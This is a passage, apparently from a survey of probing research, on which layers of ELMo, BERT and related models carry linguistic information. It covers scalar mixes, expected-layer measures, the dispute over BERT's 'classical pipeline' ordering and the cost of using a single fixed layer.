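| None (random weights) | none | 52.14 | 39.26 | 39.39 |
| Finding conjuncts | Penn Treebank | 50.24 | 49.93 | 48.42 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Penn Treebank | 56.21 | 63.86 | 64.15 |
| Naming grammatical links | Penn Treebank | 56.15 | 64.41 | 63.60 |
| Supertagging | Penn Treebank | 56.70 | 64.45 | 63.71 |
| Language modelling | Penn Treebank | 66.53 | 65.91 | 65.82 |
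| Language modelling | 800 million words of news | 64.40 | 79.05 | 77.72 |

On the same text, language modelling had the highest average, but its best layer was only 2.1 points ahead of the best layer from any supervised task. When the probes could use a learned mix of all layers, the lead shrank to 0.4 points. GloVe vectors scored 60.55 on the same targets, more than any layer of the network trained to find conjuncts. Pretraining on a narrow task can therefore be worse than using ready-made word vectors that ignore context.

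The upper layer also tends to do worse here, whatever the pretraining task. Layer 2 has a lower average than layer 1 in ten of the twelve networks, although never by more than 1.7 points. Specialisation in the pretraining task explains only some of these results. It fits the network trained to find grammatical links. From layer 1 to layer 2, that network's score for finding links in a different corpus rises from 90.39 to 90.82, while its score for naming the links falls from 81.00 to 76.50 and its coreference score falls from 60.29 to 57.46. But the network trained to name the links gets slightly worse at its own task (90.04 to 89.35) and better at finding links (86.55 to 87.46).

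For an individual target task, pretraining on a closely related task usually helped more than pretraining on language modelling with the same text. The target tasks below come from web text, and each score is for the network's best single layer.

| Target task | Pretrained on the same task | Language model, Penn Treebank | Language model, 800 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.53 | 87.54 | 95.61 |
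| Finding grammatical links | 90.82 | 86.44 | 86.46 |
| Naming grammatical links | 90.04 | 86.86 | 93.01 |

Less closely related tasks also helped, but not as much. For naming grammatical links, seven of the other ten supervised tasks beat language modelling when the probe used a mix of all layers, but none did when it used a single layer.

More text had a larger effect than the choice of task. Training on 800 million words instead of the Penn Treebank raised the language model's best average from 66.53 to 79.05. Finding grammatical links was an exception. The extra text brought almost no gain there, and the network trained on that task stayed 4.4 points ahead. The comparison can't show what supervised pretraining would achieve at that scale, because it would need hundreds of millions of labelled words. The main practical advantage of language modelling is that it needs no labels.

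The extra text also changed which layer was best. With the small corpus, the language model's layer 0 is best, so the LSTM layers add nothing on average. With the large corpus, layer 1 is almost 15 points better than layer 0. Because layer 0 has no access to context, Liu and colleagues infer that the first useful features a language model learns concern individual words.

That inference is doubtful, because the small language model's layer 0 scores look too high for vectors without context. One task is naming the roles of prepositions, where a probe on a context-free layer can give each preposition only one role. The small model's layer 0 scores 50.88 on this task, over 9 points more than the large model's layer 0, which has the same design. Every other layer 0 in the study scores between 34 and 42, and GloVe scores 40.79. Some context may have entered the small model's layer 0 vectors by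 mistake. Without layer 0, language modelling would still have the highest average, but the claim about where its useful features start would be unsupported.

### Differences between the models

Comparing layers within one model is fairly safe because only depth changes, but comparing ELMo with BERT is not, because the models differ in other ways. Liu and colleagues say they did not try to control for these differences in their study, which also included the OpenAI transformer, an early GPT model.

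| Model | Contextual layers | Training text | Words or word pieces | Direction | Capital letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo variants | 2, 4 or 6 | news, sentences shuffled | 800 million | two separate one-way models | kept |
| OpenAI transformer | 12 | books | 800 million | left to right | removed |
| BERT-base and BERT-large | 12 and 24 | books and Wikipedia | 3.3 billion | both at once | kept |

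With the best layer chosen for each of ten scores, the OpenAI transformer averages 75.01, compared with 81.58 for the original ELMo and 84.09 for BERT-base. Liu and colleagues take its low average as further evidence that a model needs context from both sides of a word. But it was also trained on different text from ELMo and on less text than BERT. Its input is also lowercased, which removes a strong clue to names, and it scores 58.14 on named entities, compared with 82.85 for ELMo.

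Devlin and colleagues isolated the effect of direction better. They trained two versions of BERT-base on the same text, one to predict masked words and the other to predict each word from those to its left. Neither was trained to predict whether two passages belong together. After fine-tuning, the left-to-right version was only 0.5 points worse on sentiment (92.1 versus 92.6), but 9 points worse on paraphrase detection and 10.1 points worse on finding answers in a passage. Adding an untrained two-way LSTM on top before fine-tuning recovered 7.1 of those 10.1 points, so much of the deficit on that task came from the missing right-hand context. These results are for whole fine-tuned models, so they don't show how direction affects the layer profile.

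The ELMo variants offer the cleanest comparison between LSTMs and transformers because they share their training text and objective. Their perplexities are close, at 39.7 for the two-layer LSTM, 37.5 for the four-layer one and 40.7 for the transformer. The transformer's peak at layer 3 instead of layer 1 is therefore unlikely to come from the data. It could still come from size, because the transformer's six contextual layers have 38 million parameters in total, half as many as the two-layer LSTM's. Each profile comes from a single trained copy of the model, so small differences between neighbouring layers might disappear if the models were retrained.

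## Combining layers to locate information, and the dispute over BERT's ordering

A layer profile tests each layer on its own, so it can miss information that a probe needs several layers to recover. The alternative is to train one probe on all the layers together, with a learned weight for each. Researchers introduced this method to improve scores, but soon began to treat the weights as evidence of where a model stores different kinds of information. The best-known conclusion, only part of which has held up, is that BERT's layers follow the order of a traditional language-processing system, from parts of speech up to coreference.

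### The scalar mix

The method came with ELMo. Instead of choosing one layer, Peters and colleagues gave the downstream system a weighted sum of all of them, called a scalar mix:

$$m_k = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell \, h_k^{(\ell)}, \qquad s_\ell = \frac{e^{a_\ell}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Here $h_k^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of word $k$ at layer $\ell$, and $L$ is the last layer. The weights $s_\ell$ are positive and add up to 1, and $\gamma$ scales the result. Training adjusts $\gamma$ and the numbers $a_\ell$ along with the rest of the downstream system, while the language model stays frozen. For ELMo, this adds four parameters per task.

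Training depended on the factor $\gamma$. When the researchers used only the last layer and left $\gamma$ out, their system for judging whether one sentence follows from another scored well below what it had achieved without ELMo, and training for semantic role labeling failed completely. They also tried a penalty that pulls the weights towards a plain average of the layers.

Learning the weights improved scores only slightly. On a question-answering dataset, the system scored 80.8 F1 without ELMo, 84.7 with its last layer, 85.0 with a near-average of all layers and 85.2 with freely learned weights. The differences on two other tasks were similar. These small gains are a reason for caution in interpreting the weights. If an average does almost as well as the learned mix, many different sets of weights must give nearly the same score, and training does little to single out any one of them.

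### Centre of gravity and expected layer

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used scalar mixes to locate information in frozen BERT models. They reused the eight edge-probing tasks, in which the probe labels one or two marked spans, and summarised the results for each task in two numbers.

The centre of gravity is the average layer number, with each layer weighted by its share of the mix:

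$$\text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s_\ell$$

The expected layer uses scores instead of weights. Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes, each with a scalar mix of layer 0 up to some layer $\ell$. If $S(\ell)$ is that probe's F1 score, then $\Delta(\ell) = S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)$ is the gain from adding layer $\ell$, and

$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta(\ell)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta(\ell)}$$

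This second procedure is known as cumulative scoring. Take an invented model with four contextual layers and these results on one task:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the full mix | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Score with layers up to this one | 70 | 82 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Gain | | 12 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The centre of gravity is 0.15 + 0.40 + 1.20 + 0.60 = 2.35. The expected layer is (12 + 8 + 9 + 4) / 20 = 1.65. The expected layer excludes the 70 points from layer 0, so it describes only the examples that need context. In part-of-speech tagging, those examples are a small minority, since BERT's layer 0 already gives the right tag 89 percent of the time.

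The two numbers differ here for the same reason as in BERT-large. In BERT-large, the largest gains were mostly in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that probes can guess many examples from shallow cues in early layers. A probe with access to every layer doesn't need those cues and puts most weight on layers near the last one that still improves the score.

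### The claimed order

Traditional language-processing systems were often pipelines, in which one program tagged parts of speech, the next used the tags to parse the sentence, and later ones identified who did what to whom. Tenney and colleagues report that BERT represents the same steps in the same sequence: parts of speech, constituents (phrases), dependencies (grammatical links between words), semantic roles, and coreference. The general order was the same in BERT-base and BERT-large, and each task appeared at about the same relative depth in both models.

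Their abstract also places named entities between parsing and semantic roles, but the order in their results omits entities. Many entity examples needed only layer 1, while others kept improving up to the highest layers. Two other tasks had no clear location: naming the relation between two things, and identifying semantic proto-roles (properties such as whether a participant in an event acted on purpose). On both, the mixing weights were close to equal and the score rose gradually through nearly the whole network.

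Tenney and colleagues called the study exploratory and warned that it covered one model, that a probe can miss information, and that finding information in a layer does not show how BERT uses it. They also found that the order holds only on average. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on lower layers labelled "toronto" as a place. In higher layers, after the role probe had identified it as the thing being "smoked", the entity label changed to organisation, meaning the sports team. A strict pipeline would have settled the entity's type before its role.

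Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. For each of the ten SentEval probing tasks, they trained a separate probe on every layer of BERT-base, using the vector of the opening [CLS] token. They concluded that surface information is in the bottom layers, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top.

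| Task | Type, according to Jawahar and colleagues | Best layer | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 3 | 96.2 |
| Which word the sentence contains | surface | 4 | 69.8 |
| Depth of the parse tree | syntactic | 6 | 41.3 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | syntactic | 7 | 84.1 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | syntactic | 9 | 87.0 |
| Tense of the main verb | semantic | 9 | 90.0 |
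| Number of the subject | semantic | 6 | 88.1 |
| Number of the object | semantic | 7 | 82.2 |
| A noun or verb replaced | semantic | 12 | 65.2 |
| Two joined clauses swapped | semantic | 9 | 78.7 |

The surface tasks clearly belong to the lower layers. Accuracy on sentence length falls to 69.5 percent at layer 12, where an untrained BERT reaches 90.9 percent, so pretraining makes sentence length harder to extract from the upper layers. The division between syntax and semantics is much less clear, because all three tasks labelled syntactic and four of the five labelled semantic peak between layers 6 and 9.

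### Testing the order with statistics

Both groups had judged the order by looking at their results. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested it with correlations. They ranked the SentEval surface tasks 1, syntactic tasks 2 and semantic tasks 3, and compared these ranks with each task's best layer. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of items, 0 when agreements and disagreements balance, and −1 when they disagree on every pair. $\tau$ was 0.596 for all ten tasks and 0.269 without the two surface tasks.

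Comparing the tasks in pairs shows why. Every pair of a surface task and a task of another type follows the claimed order. Of the 15 pairs of a syntactic and a semantic task, the semantic task peaks at a higher layer in eight, a lower layer in three and the same layer in four. Some peaks are also only slightly above the accuracy at other layers. Accuracy on tense stays between 89.5 and 90.0 percent from layer 5 to layer 12, so another of those layers could easily have been the best.

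The weak correlation depends heavily on the labels, however. Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that tense, subject number and object number are arguably grammatical rather than semantic. If these three count as syntactic, $\tau$ without the surface tasks rises from 0.269 to about 0.60, and no pair is in the wrong order. Only two semantic tasks then remain, far too few to support the claim that BERT's layers follow the order. But the low correlation does not prove that they lack it, so these ten tasks are a poor test of the claim either way.

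Niu and colleagues correlated the claimed order with each of the two summary numbers from the edge-probing results. The correlation was 0.933 for the expected layer but only 0.319 for the centre of gravity, which is not significantly different from zero with eight tasks. The second correlation may be low partly because Niu and colleagues included relations and proto-roles, the two tasks that Tenney and colleagues had described as spread over the whole network and had not placed in their order. Still, the centre of gravity gives little support to an order that both measures were said to support.

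The 0.933 correlation, though strong, has another possible explanation. Niu and colleagues found that the claimed order also correlates strongly, at −0.869, with how unevenly the gains are distributed over layers. The gains are concentrated in a few layers for the "earlier" tasks and spread out for the "later" ones. In BERT-large, a task that gains equally from all 24 layers has the same expected layer, 12.5, as a task that gains equally from layers 12 and 13 alone. On all eight tasks the largest single gain falls within the first four layers, and on six of them it comes from layer 1. A higher expected layer can therefore mean that improvement continues through more layers, even if it starts just as early.

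Niu and colleagues conclude that the data fit a different account equally well, in which all the layers carry surface, syntactic and semantic information in parallel and the semantic information is more evenly spread. That seems right, at least for the summary numbers.

They also built a probe, GridLoc, which learns a separate set of layer weights for each sentence, as well as weights for the word positions. They trained it on the SentEval tasks 20 times, with different random starting values each time. The layer with the highest weight varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.4 layers depending on the task. It also varied between runs. For detecting swapped words, the standard deviation across sentences was 2.16 layers in one run and 0.78 in another. Over all runs, $\tau$ was 0.503 with the surface tasks and 0.134 without them.

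The word positions that GridLoc weighted most heavily were more stable than the layers. For tense, it nearly always put most weight on the verb, regardless of layer. The exception was parse-tree depth, where it gave more weight to prepositions around layer 3 and to nouns around layer 7. Both are parts of speech, so on the pipeline account, information about them should be found at the same depth.

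### Whether layer numbers can be averaged

Niu and colleagues' more fundamental objection is that weighting gains by layer number is a statistical fallacy, because layer numbers are ordinal and give the order of the layers but not the distances between them. Averaging them means treating the step from layer 1 to layer 2 as equal to the step from layer 3 to layer 4.

Suppose task A gets all its gain from layer 2, while task B gets half from layer 1 and half from layer 4. Their expected layers are 2 and 2.5, so B appears to come later. But if layers 3 and 4 hardly change the vectors, one might reasonably place them at depths 2.1 and 2.2. Task B's average depth is then 1.6, so it appears to come earlier than A, even though the order of the layers hasn't changed.

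"Fallacy" is too strong, in my view of what the number could legitimately mean, if someone wants only to count processing steps.

BERT's blocks all have the same design and size, so the average number of blocks before an answer becomes available is meaningful, but it does not measure how far the representation has developed by then.

Adding a layer can also lower a probe's score, even though the probe then has strictly more information. Tenney and colleagues attribute these drops to overfitting. The layer's gain is then negative. If layer 4 in the invented model had lowered the score from 89 to 85, the expected layer would be (12 + 8 + 9 − 16) / 15 = 0.87, which is below layer 1, the lowest layer in the average.

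### How vector length distorts the weights

The centre of gravity has a weakness that cumulative scores largely avoid. A layer's contribution to the mix is its weight times its vector, so dividing the vector by some number $c$ and multiplying the weight by $c$ changes nothing:

$$\gamma s_\ell \, h^{(\ell)} = (c \, \gamma s_\ell) \, \frac{h^{(\ell)}}{c}$$

If layer $\ell$'s vectors are $c_\ell$ times shorter than before, the weights that give the same mix, rescaled to add up to 1, are

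$$s'_\ell = \frac{c_\ell \, s_\ell}{\sum_j c_j \, s_j}$$

and $\gamma$ grows to make up the difference. In the invented model, making layer 0's vectors ten times shorter raises that layer's weight from 0.10 to 0.53. The centre of gravity falls from 2.35 to 1.24, although the layers contain the same information and the probe makes the same predictions.

Fayyaz and colleagues found this problem in XLNet, whose layer 0 vectors are far shorter than those of its other layers. An earlier study had concluded from mixing weights that XLNet relies heavily on layer 0 for coreference, but the large weight may only compensate for the short vectors. Vector lengths vary much less across BERT's layers, so the distortion should be smaller there. Normalising each layer before mixing is one remedy, and Peters and colleagues had already found that it helped in some cases with ELMo.

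Fayyaz and colleagues instead probed each layer separately and scored it by compression, the codelength-based measure. They compared the 12-layer versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA on five edge-probing tasks. XLNet learns to predict words in random orders, and ELECTRA learns to detect which words in a text have been replaced by a second network trained alongside it. Fayyaz and colleagues concluded that, compared with BERT, linguistic knowledge lies in earlier layers in XLNet and in deeper layers in ELECTRA. They found the same pattern when they trained classifiers on frozen layers for a sentence-inference task.

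The detailed scores support the XLNet result better than the ELECTRA one. XLNet's compression peaks at layer 4 for both entities and semantic roles, compared with layers 9 and 7 in BERT. ELECTRA peaks later than BERT on coreference, at layer 10 instead of 9, and its compression there is much higher (5.88 versus 4.58). But ELECTRA and BERT both peak at layer 7 on semantic roles, and ELECTRA peaks earlier on entities and relations. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that BERT and XLNet lose linguistic information near the top because they have to recover particular words there, while ELECTRA's task of detecting replaced words requires more context.

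BERT's peaks only partly follow the claimed order. Coreference peaks late, at layer 9, but semantic roles peak at layer 7, before dependencies at layer 8. Compression for semantic roles is almost the same at layers 7 and 8, so this is weak evidence for the reverse order, but it does not support the idea that BERT processes dependencies before semantic roles.

### Distance as a hidden cause

Even a reliable difference in depth between two tasks might come from the distance between the relevant words rather than from syntax or meaning. Coreference often links words that are far apart, while a name usually covers a few neighbouring words. To examine this, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, computed expected layers for seven edge-probing tasks in BERT-base, leaving out part-of-speech tagging. They divided the test examples by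 context length, the distance from the first to the last word of the marked span or spans.

The expected layer rose as longer examples of coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations were included. Jawahar and colleagues had found something similar within a single task: predicting whether a verb is singular or plural took more layers when the subject was further away. With no misleading noun between subject and verb, layer 5 scored 94.98, close to the best layer's 95.68. With one such noun, layer 5 scored 63.12 and the best layer 75.66.

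Differences in context length can reverse the order of two tasks. Slobodkin and colleagues found that dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every range of lengths. Yet dependencies came out higher when they compared long dependency examples with short entity examples. A simplified case with invented numbers shows how this happens:

| Task | Expected layer, short examples | Expected layer, long examples | Share of long examples | Average |
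|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 2 | 5 | 80% | 4.4 |
| Entities | 3 | 6 | 20% | 3.6 |

Dependencies come one layer earlier at either length, but later on average, because most of the dependency examples are long. To remove this effect, Slobodkin and colleagues gave both tasks the same distribution of lengths. If $E(t, c)$ is the expected layer of task $t$ at context length $c$, the corrected difference is

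$$\sum_c \big[ E(t_2, c) - E(t_1, c) \big] \, P(c \mid t_1)$$

where $P(c \mid t_1)$ is the share of task $t_1$'s examples with that length. For the invented case, with dependencies as $t_1$, the difference changes from −0.8 to +1. In the real data, the correction moved some differences by as much as 1.24 layers and reversed the order of some pairs.

Choosing the lengths for each task freely could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks. The data therefore still exclude about 96 percent of the 5,040 possible rankings, even allowing for extreme choices such as only long examples for one task and only short ones for another. The more serious problem is that if coreference appears late because its words are far apart, its depth is no evidence that BERT handles meaning after grammar.

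### Where information first appears

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argue that a pipeline should be judged by where each step adds something new. A part-of-speech tagger has its place in a pipeline because it adds the tags at that point, however long later programs go on using them. They therefore measured what each layer adds to the one directly below it:

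$$\text{gain}_\ell = \text{accuracy}(h^{(\ell)} \text{ and } h^{(\ell-1)} \text{ together}) - \text{accuracy}(h^{(\ell-1)} \text{ alone})$$

They set negative gains to zero and divided each gain by the total to get each layer's share of the new information. Unlike the expected layer, these shares do not average layer numbers.

They applied this to two pairs of tasks in seven BERT models, each for a different language. The first pair split part-of-speech tagging into words with their most frequent tag and words with a less frequent one, such as "play" as a noun in a corpus where it is mostly a verb. The less frequent tags need more context, so one would expect them to come in later layers. The second pair was finding a word's grammatical head and finding the head of that head, its grandparent, which should also come later.

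By plain accuracy, both expectations held. The best layer averaged 3.6 for usual tags and 6.1 for unusual ones, and 6.1 for heads and 6.7 for grandparents. But the largest gains came in the first few layers for all four, and they came earlier for unusual tags than for usual ones. Layer 1 supplied 35 percent of the new information about unusual tags and 24 percent of that about usual tags. The expected order held only for the other pair. The first three layers supplied 67 percent of the new information about heads and 61 percent of that about grandparents.

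By plain accuracy, the best layer was deeper for unusual tags than for usual ones in all seven models, but no other comparison gave the same result in every model. The models differ in training data as well as language, so the cause is unclear. The measure also counts information as new twice if it disappears at one layer and returns at another. Even so, it makes the early layers look much more important than a plot of accuracy does, because accuracy can stay high for many layers after the model has incorporated most of the useful context.

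### What remains of the order

On average across many sentences, surface properties are easiest to extract from BERT's lower layers, and information that depends on more distant words tends to become available in later layers. The evidence does not support the stronger claims that BERT has a boundary between syntactic and semantic layers or follows a fixed sequence of steps for each sentence.

Newer work supports a progression from local to wider structure within syntax. *Derivational Probing* (2025) computes expected layers for parts of a parse tree. Its probe learns a linear map of the word vectors so that the distance between two mapped vectors approximates the number of grammatical links between the words. In "The film received positive reviews from critics", the small structures are phrases such as "positive reviews", and the large one consists of the main verb and the words directly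 attached to it. In both sizes of BERT, the small structures had lower expected layers than the large one, averaged over five random starting values. In GPT-2, both emerged at about the same depth.

This result has the same limits as other expected-layer results. Distance could also explain it, since links to the main verb are often longer than links inside a phrase. The study also suggests that BERT makes agreement errors when the large structure forms at the wrong depth. But the errors coincided with early formation in BERT-base and late formation in BERT-large, and there were only 16 errors in the first model and 17 in the second.

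Penn, who co-wrote the 2022 reappraisal, has since returned to a version of the original claim. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) examine how the angles between a text's vectors relate to their lengths, without using probes. They call a token a repelling magnet if vectors pointing in a similar direction to its own tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be long. In the early layers of BERT and four other models, the repelling magnets were mostly function words such as "the" and "of", but this pattern faded in deeper layers.

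They then fine-tuned BERT for tagging and for sentiment, and set the vectors of strong magnets to zero. Removing the repelling magnets at layer 1 cut tagging accuracy from 91.5 to 6.8 percent and sentiment accuracy from 94.9 to 61.1 percent. Removing the same number of random tokens cut tagging accuracy only to 74.0 percent. At layer 12, removing the attracting magnets lowered sentiment accuracy to 69.6 percent but left tagging accuracy at 90.2 percent.

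This is evidence about what the model uses, which probes cannot provide. But the two interventions differed in the kinds of words they removed as well as in depth. The early magnets were mostly function words, while the late ones in the sentiment model were often words like "stunning" and "compelling", which would matter for sentiment at any layer. Removing the same words at both depths would show how much of the effect comes from the layer.

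## Where the best layer for one task fails on another

A scalar mix avoids having to choose a layer, but it needs new weights for every task and uses all the layers. Storing one vector per word and reusing it for several tasks requires settling on a single layer. The performance lost by doing this depends on how much the tasks' layer profiles differ. How far apart the tasks' best layers are does not measure this loss, because two layers can be at very different depths and score almost the same.

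### Fixed-layer loss

The fixed-layer loss is the best layer's score on a task minus the score of the layer one actually uses. If $S_t(k)$ is the score of layer $k$ on task $t$, the loss from using layer $\ell$ is

$$\text{loss}_t(\ell) = \max_k S_t(k) - S_t(\ell)$$

Liu and colleagues published every layer's score, so we can calculate how much BERT-base's score drops when the best layer for one task is used for another. In the table, chunking means dividing a sentence into short phrases.

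| Task | Best layer | Score there | Loss at layer 6 | Loss at layer 8 | Loss at layer 9 | Loss at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supertagging | 8 | 93.67 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.16 | 1.46 |
| Part of speech | 6 | 96.95 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Chunking | 7 | 92.64 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 3.26 |
| Named entities | 9 | 82.71 | 1.90 | 0.26 | 0 | 2.07 |
| Grammatical errors | 11 | 43.30 | 5.45 | 1.22 | 0.10 | 3.43 |
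| Conjuncts | 9 | 43.93 | 8.67 | 1.67 | 0 | 4.59 |
| Event factuality | 9 and 11 | 75.11 | 3.85 | 1.62 | 0 | 1.34 |
| Preposition roles | 8 | 79.61 | 3.51 | 0 | 0.22 | 1.54 |
| Mean | | | 3.03 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 2.32 |

Compared with choosing the best layer for each task, using layer 8 for all eight tasks scores 0.68 points lower on average and never more than 1.67 lower. The last layer scores 2.32 points lower on average and 4.59 lower on conjuncts. Layer 9 does better than either, so on these tasks a single layer of BERT-base is nearly as good as the best layer for each.

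Layer 6 is a much worse choice. It is the best layer for part-of-speech tagging, but it loses more points across the eight tasks than the last layer does. Part-of-speech tagging is a poor basis for choosing a layer because layers 4 to 12 all score within 0.9 points of each other on it.

The losses behind these averages are uneven across tasks. The grammatical error, conjunct and event factuality tasks account for 83 percent of layer 8's total loss. The last layer's smallest loss is 0.86 points on part of speech, which is still 28 percent more tagging errors than the best layer makes. The last layer loses more points on event factuality than on part of speech, but a smaller share of the improvement from layer 0 to the best layer (6 percent, compared with 12 percent).

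### Exceptions within one suite

In BERT-large, layer 17 is the best compromise on the same eight tasks, with an average loss of 0.35 points. None of those tasks involves pairs of words, but coreference does, and there layer 17 scores 75.93 while layer 21 scores 81.14, a loss of 5.21 points. Coreference scores stay between 73.0 and 76.2 from layer 0 to layer 17, then reach 80.47 by layer 19, as scores on most other tasks start to decline. The distance between the two mentions might explain why coreference needs more layers, but BERT-base shows no such jump, and its best layer for coreference scores only 1.95 points above its layer 0.

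ELMo's layer 1 is the best on 19 of the 21 scores, and using it for all of them lowers the average by 0.14 points compared with using the best layer for each. One exception is coreference, where layer 0 scores 72.89, layer 1 scores 71.33 and layer 2 scores 68.46. Layer 0 scores about the same as GloVe, and the LSTM layers make the answer harder to extract. A plausible reason is that two mentions of the same person often share a word, which a probe can detect most easily if the word has the same vector everywhere. In the scalar mixes that Tenney and colleagues trained on ELMo, layer 1 was the most informative for every task, but the weights for coreference were only weakly concentrated.

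The other exception is preposition roles, where layer 2 does better than layer 1. The scores on this task are all multiples of 1/456, so the test set probably contains 456 prepositions, and layer 2 gets six more of them right than layer 1. In BERT-base, layer 8 gets one more right than layer 9.

### Changing the text or the labels

The best layer for a task can change with the data. Liu and colleagues tested part-of-speech tagging on news and web text. BERT-base does best at layer 6 on news and layer 8 on web text, but layer 6 scores only 0.06 points lower than layer 8 on web text. The difference is larger in the OpenAI transformer, where layer 4 is best on web text and ties for best on news. Layer 7 scores 0.57 points lower than layer 4 on news and 4.78 points lower on web text. Unstable probe training may be part of the cause, since the web-text score drops from 89.93 at layer 1 to 85.27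 at layer 2, then returns to 89.67 at layer 3.

*A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) kept the sentences the same and changed only the scheme for naming semantic roles, to isolate the effect of the labels.

| Scheme | How it names the roles | Labels in the English data | Labels in the German data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | numbered roles whose exact meaning depends on the verb | 5 | 10 |
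| VerbNet | general roles shared by all verbs, such as Agent | 23 | 29 |
| FrameNet | roles tied to a kind of situation, such as Buyer and Seller | 189 | 300 |

Kuznetsov and Gurevych probed multilingual BERT by predicting a participant's semantic role from its vector and the verb's, with a separate scalar mix (a learned weighting of the layers) for each. For the participant, the weights fell mostly on the layers that were also used to label grammatical relations, whichever role scheme was used. For the verb, the probe relied on those same layers with English PropBank, but with VerbNet and FrameNet it relied on lower layers, the ones that best identified the word itself. They point out that VerbNet and FrameNet both group verbs by meaning, so a probe has to identify the verb before it can predict the role.

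The German results count against the number of labels as a simpler explanation. German PropBank has only 10 labels, yet its weights for the verb resembled those for VerbNet and FrameNet. Its labels come from a FrameNet corpus that researchers converted to PropBank's numbering, and the numbers stay consistent within each kind of situation. That supports the explanation based on verb meaning, although the German dataset is also much smaller, with 2,800 sentences compared with 11,300.

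Dividing a task into parts can also change which layers get the most weight. Tenney and colleagues had found almost equal weights for all layers when one probe predicted every semantic proto-role at once. Kuznetsov and Gurevych predicted eleven proto-role properties separately. For some of these properties, the layers with the most weight for the participant's vector were the same as for grammatical links. These were mostly properties of agents, such as acting on purpose, and agents tend to be the subject of the sentence.

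All these results rest on mixing weights, which depend on vector length and can vary without much effect on the score. The results are evidence that a probe draws on different layers under different schemes, but they do not show how many points it would lose by using the wrong layer.

### Words, sentences and pooling

The layer where a given piece of information is easiest to extract can depend on whether the probe's task concerns a word or a whole sentence. In *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020) used BERT-base's vector for the opening [CLS] marker to predict 68 numerical features of a sentence, including its length, parse tree depth and share of nouns. They fitted a linear regression at each layer on 23,943 English sentences and scored it by rank correlation.

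Scores for predicting the proportions of different parts of speech were already falling by the third layer, while features such as the order of subject and verb, or the use of subordinate clauses, became easier to predict in the middle layers. In the same model, the probes of Liu and colleagues tagged individual words best at layer 6. This is compatible with the falling scores because a word's own vector can represent its part of speech increasingly well while the [CLS] vector loses information about the proportions of nouns and verbs.

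Miaschi and colleagues also clustered the 68 features by their scores across layers, and the clusters didn't follow the usual linguistic categories. This is limited evidence about depth because the clustering compared the scores themselves. Two features that peak at the same layer could end up in different clusters just because BERT predicts one of them better.

SentEval and DiscoEval also concern whole sentences, but BERT-base's best layers are on average almost four layers deeper on DiscoEval than on SentEval. Chen and colleagues suggest that discourse tasks need higher-level structure, which deeper layers capture. Within SentEval, BERT's shallow layers did better on the similarity and probing tasks, but not on sentence classification.

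The suites differ in other ways too. Some of SentEval's similarity tasks involve no training, and BERT's [CLS] vector suits them badly. On these tasks, BERT-base had a mean correlation of 30.1 with [CLS] vectors averaged over all layers, while ELMo had 60.9 with vectors averaged over layers and words. DiscoEval resembles BERT's second pretraining task, in which the model uses the last layer's [CLS] vector to predict whether two passages belong together. This resemblance may favour deep layers on DiscoEval for reasons that have little to do with discourse in general. It can't fully explain why the best layers are deeper on DiscoEval, because the same is true of ELMo, which has no such pretraining task, though only by half a layer on average.

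*Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation* (2022), Mingda Chen's thesis, repeats the DiscoEval comparison and adds EntEval, a suite of tasks about people, places and other entities. BERT's lower layers were better at judging how similar or related two entities are, and its higher layers were better on all the other tasks. The similarity task was also the only zero-shot one, so the lower layers' advantage may be due to the readout rather than the subject matter.

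Pooling, the step that turns many word vectors into one, also affects which layer does best. *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models* (2021) compared the [CLS] vector with an average over all the words and found that the average generally did worse in BERT's last layers. For the same model and task, a study that averages will therefore tend to find an earlier best layer than one that uses [CLS]. But on the sentence classification tasks Reimers and Gurevych used, the two kinds of last-layer vector were almost equally accurate.

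Discourse tasks also differ from one another. In the same study, a Chinese BERT's score for predicting the next sentence rose from 0.30 at layer 1 to 0.90 at layer 5, while its score for predicting a connective such as "but" stayed at 0.35 or 0.36 over those layers.

### Shallow cues

A probe can get many answers right from a property that has little to do with the task, and its scores across layers may then reflect how well each layer encodes that property. In the study by Miaschi and colleagues, the most likely such property is sentence length. The 68 features had an average correlation of 0.38 with length alone, compared with 0.69 with BERT's predictions. For features of the parse tree, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.78, so a layer could do well on tree depth largely because it encodes sentence length.

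Reporting such a baseline reveals the problem but cannot correct a layer profile, because the baseline is the same for every layer and subtracting it leaves the best layer unchanged. To correct the profile, researchers have to remove the cue from the vectors or the data.

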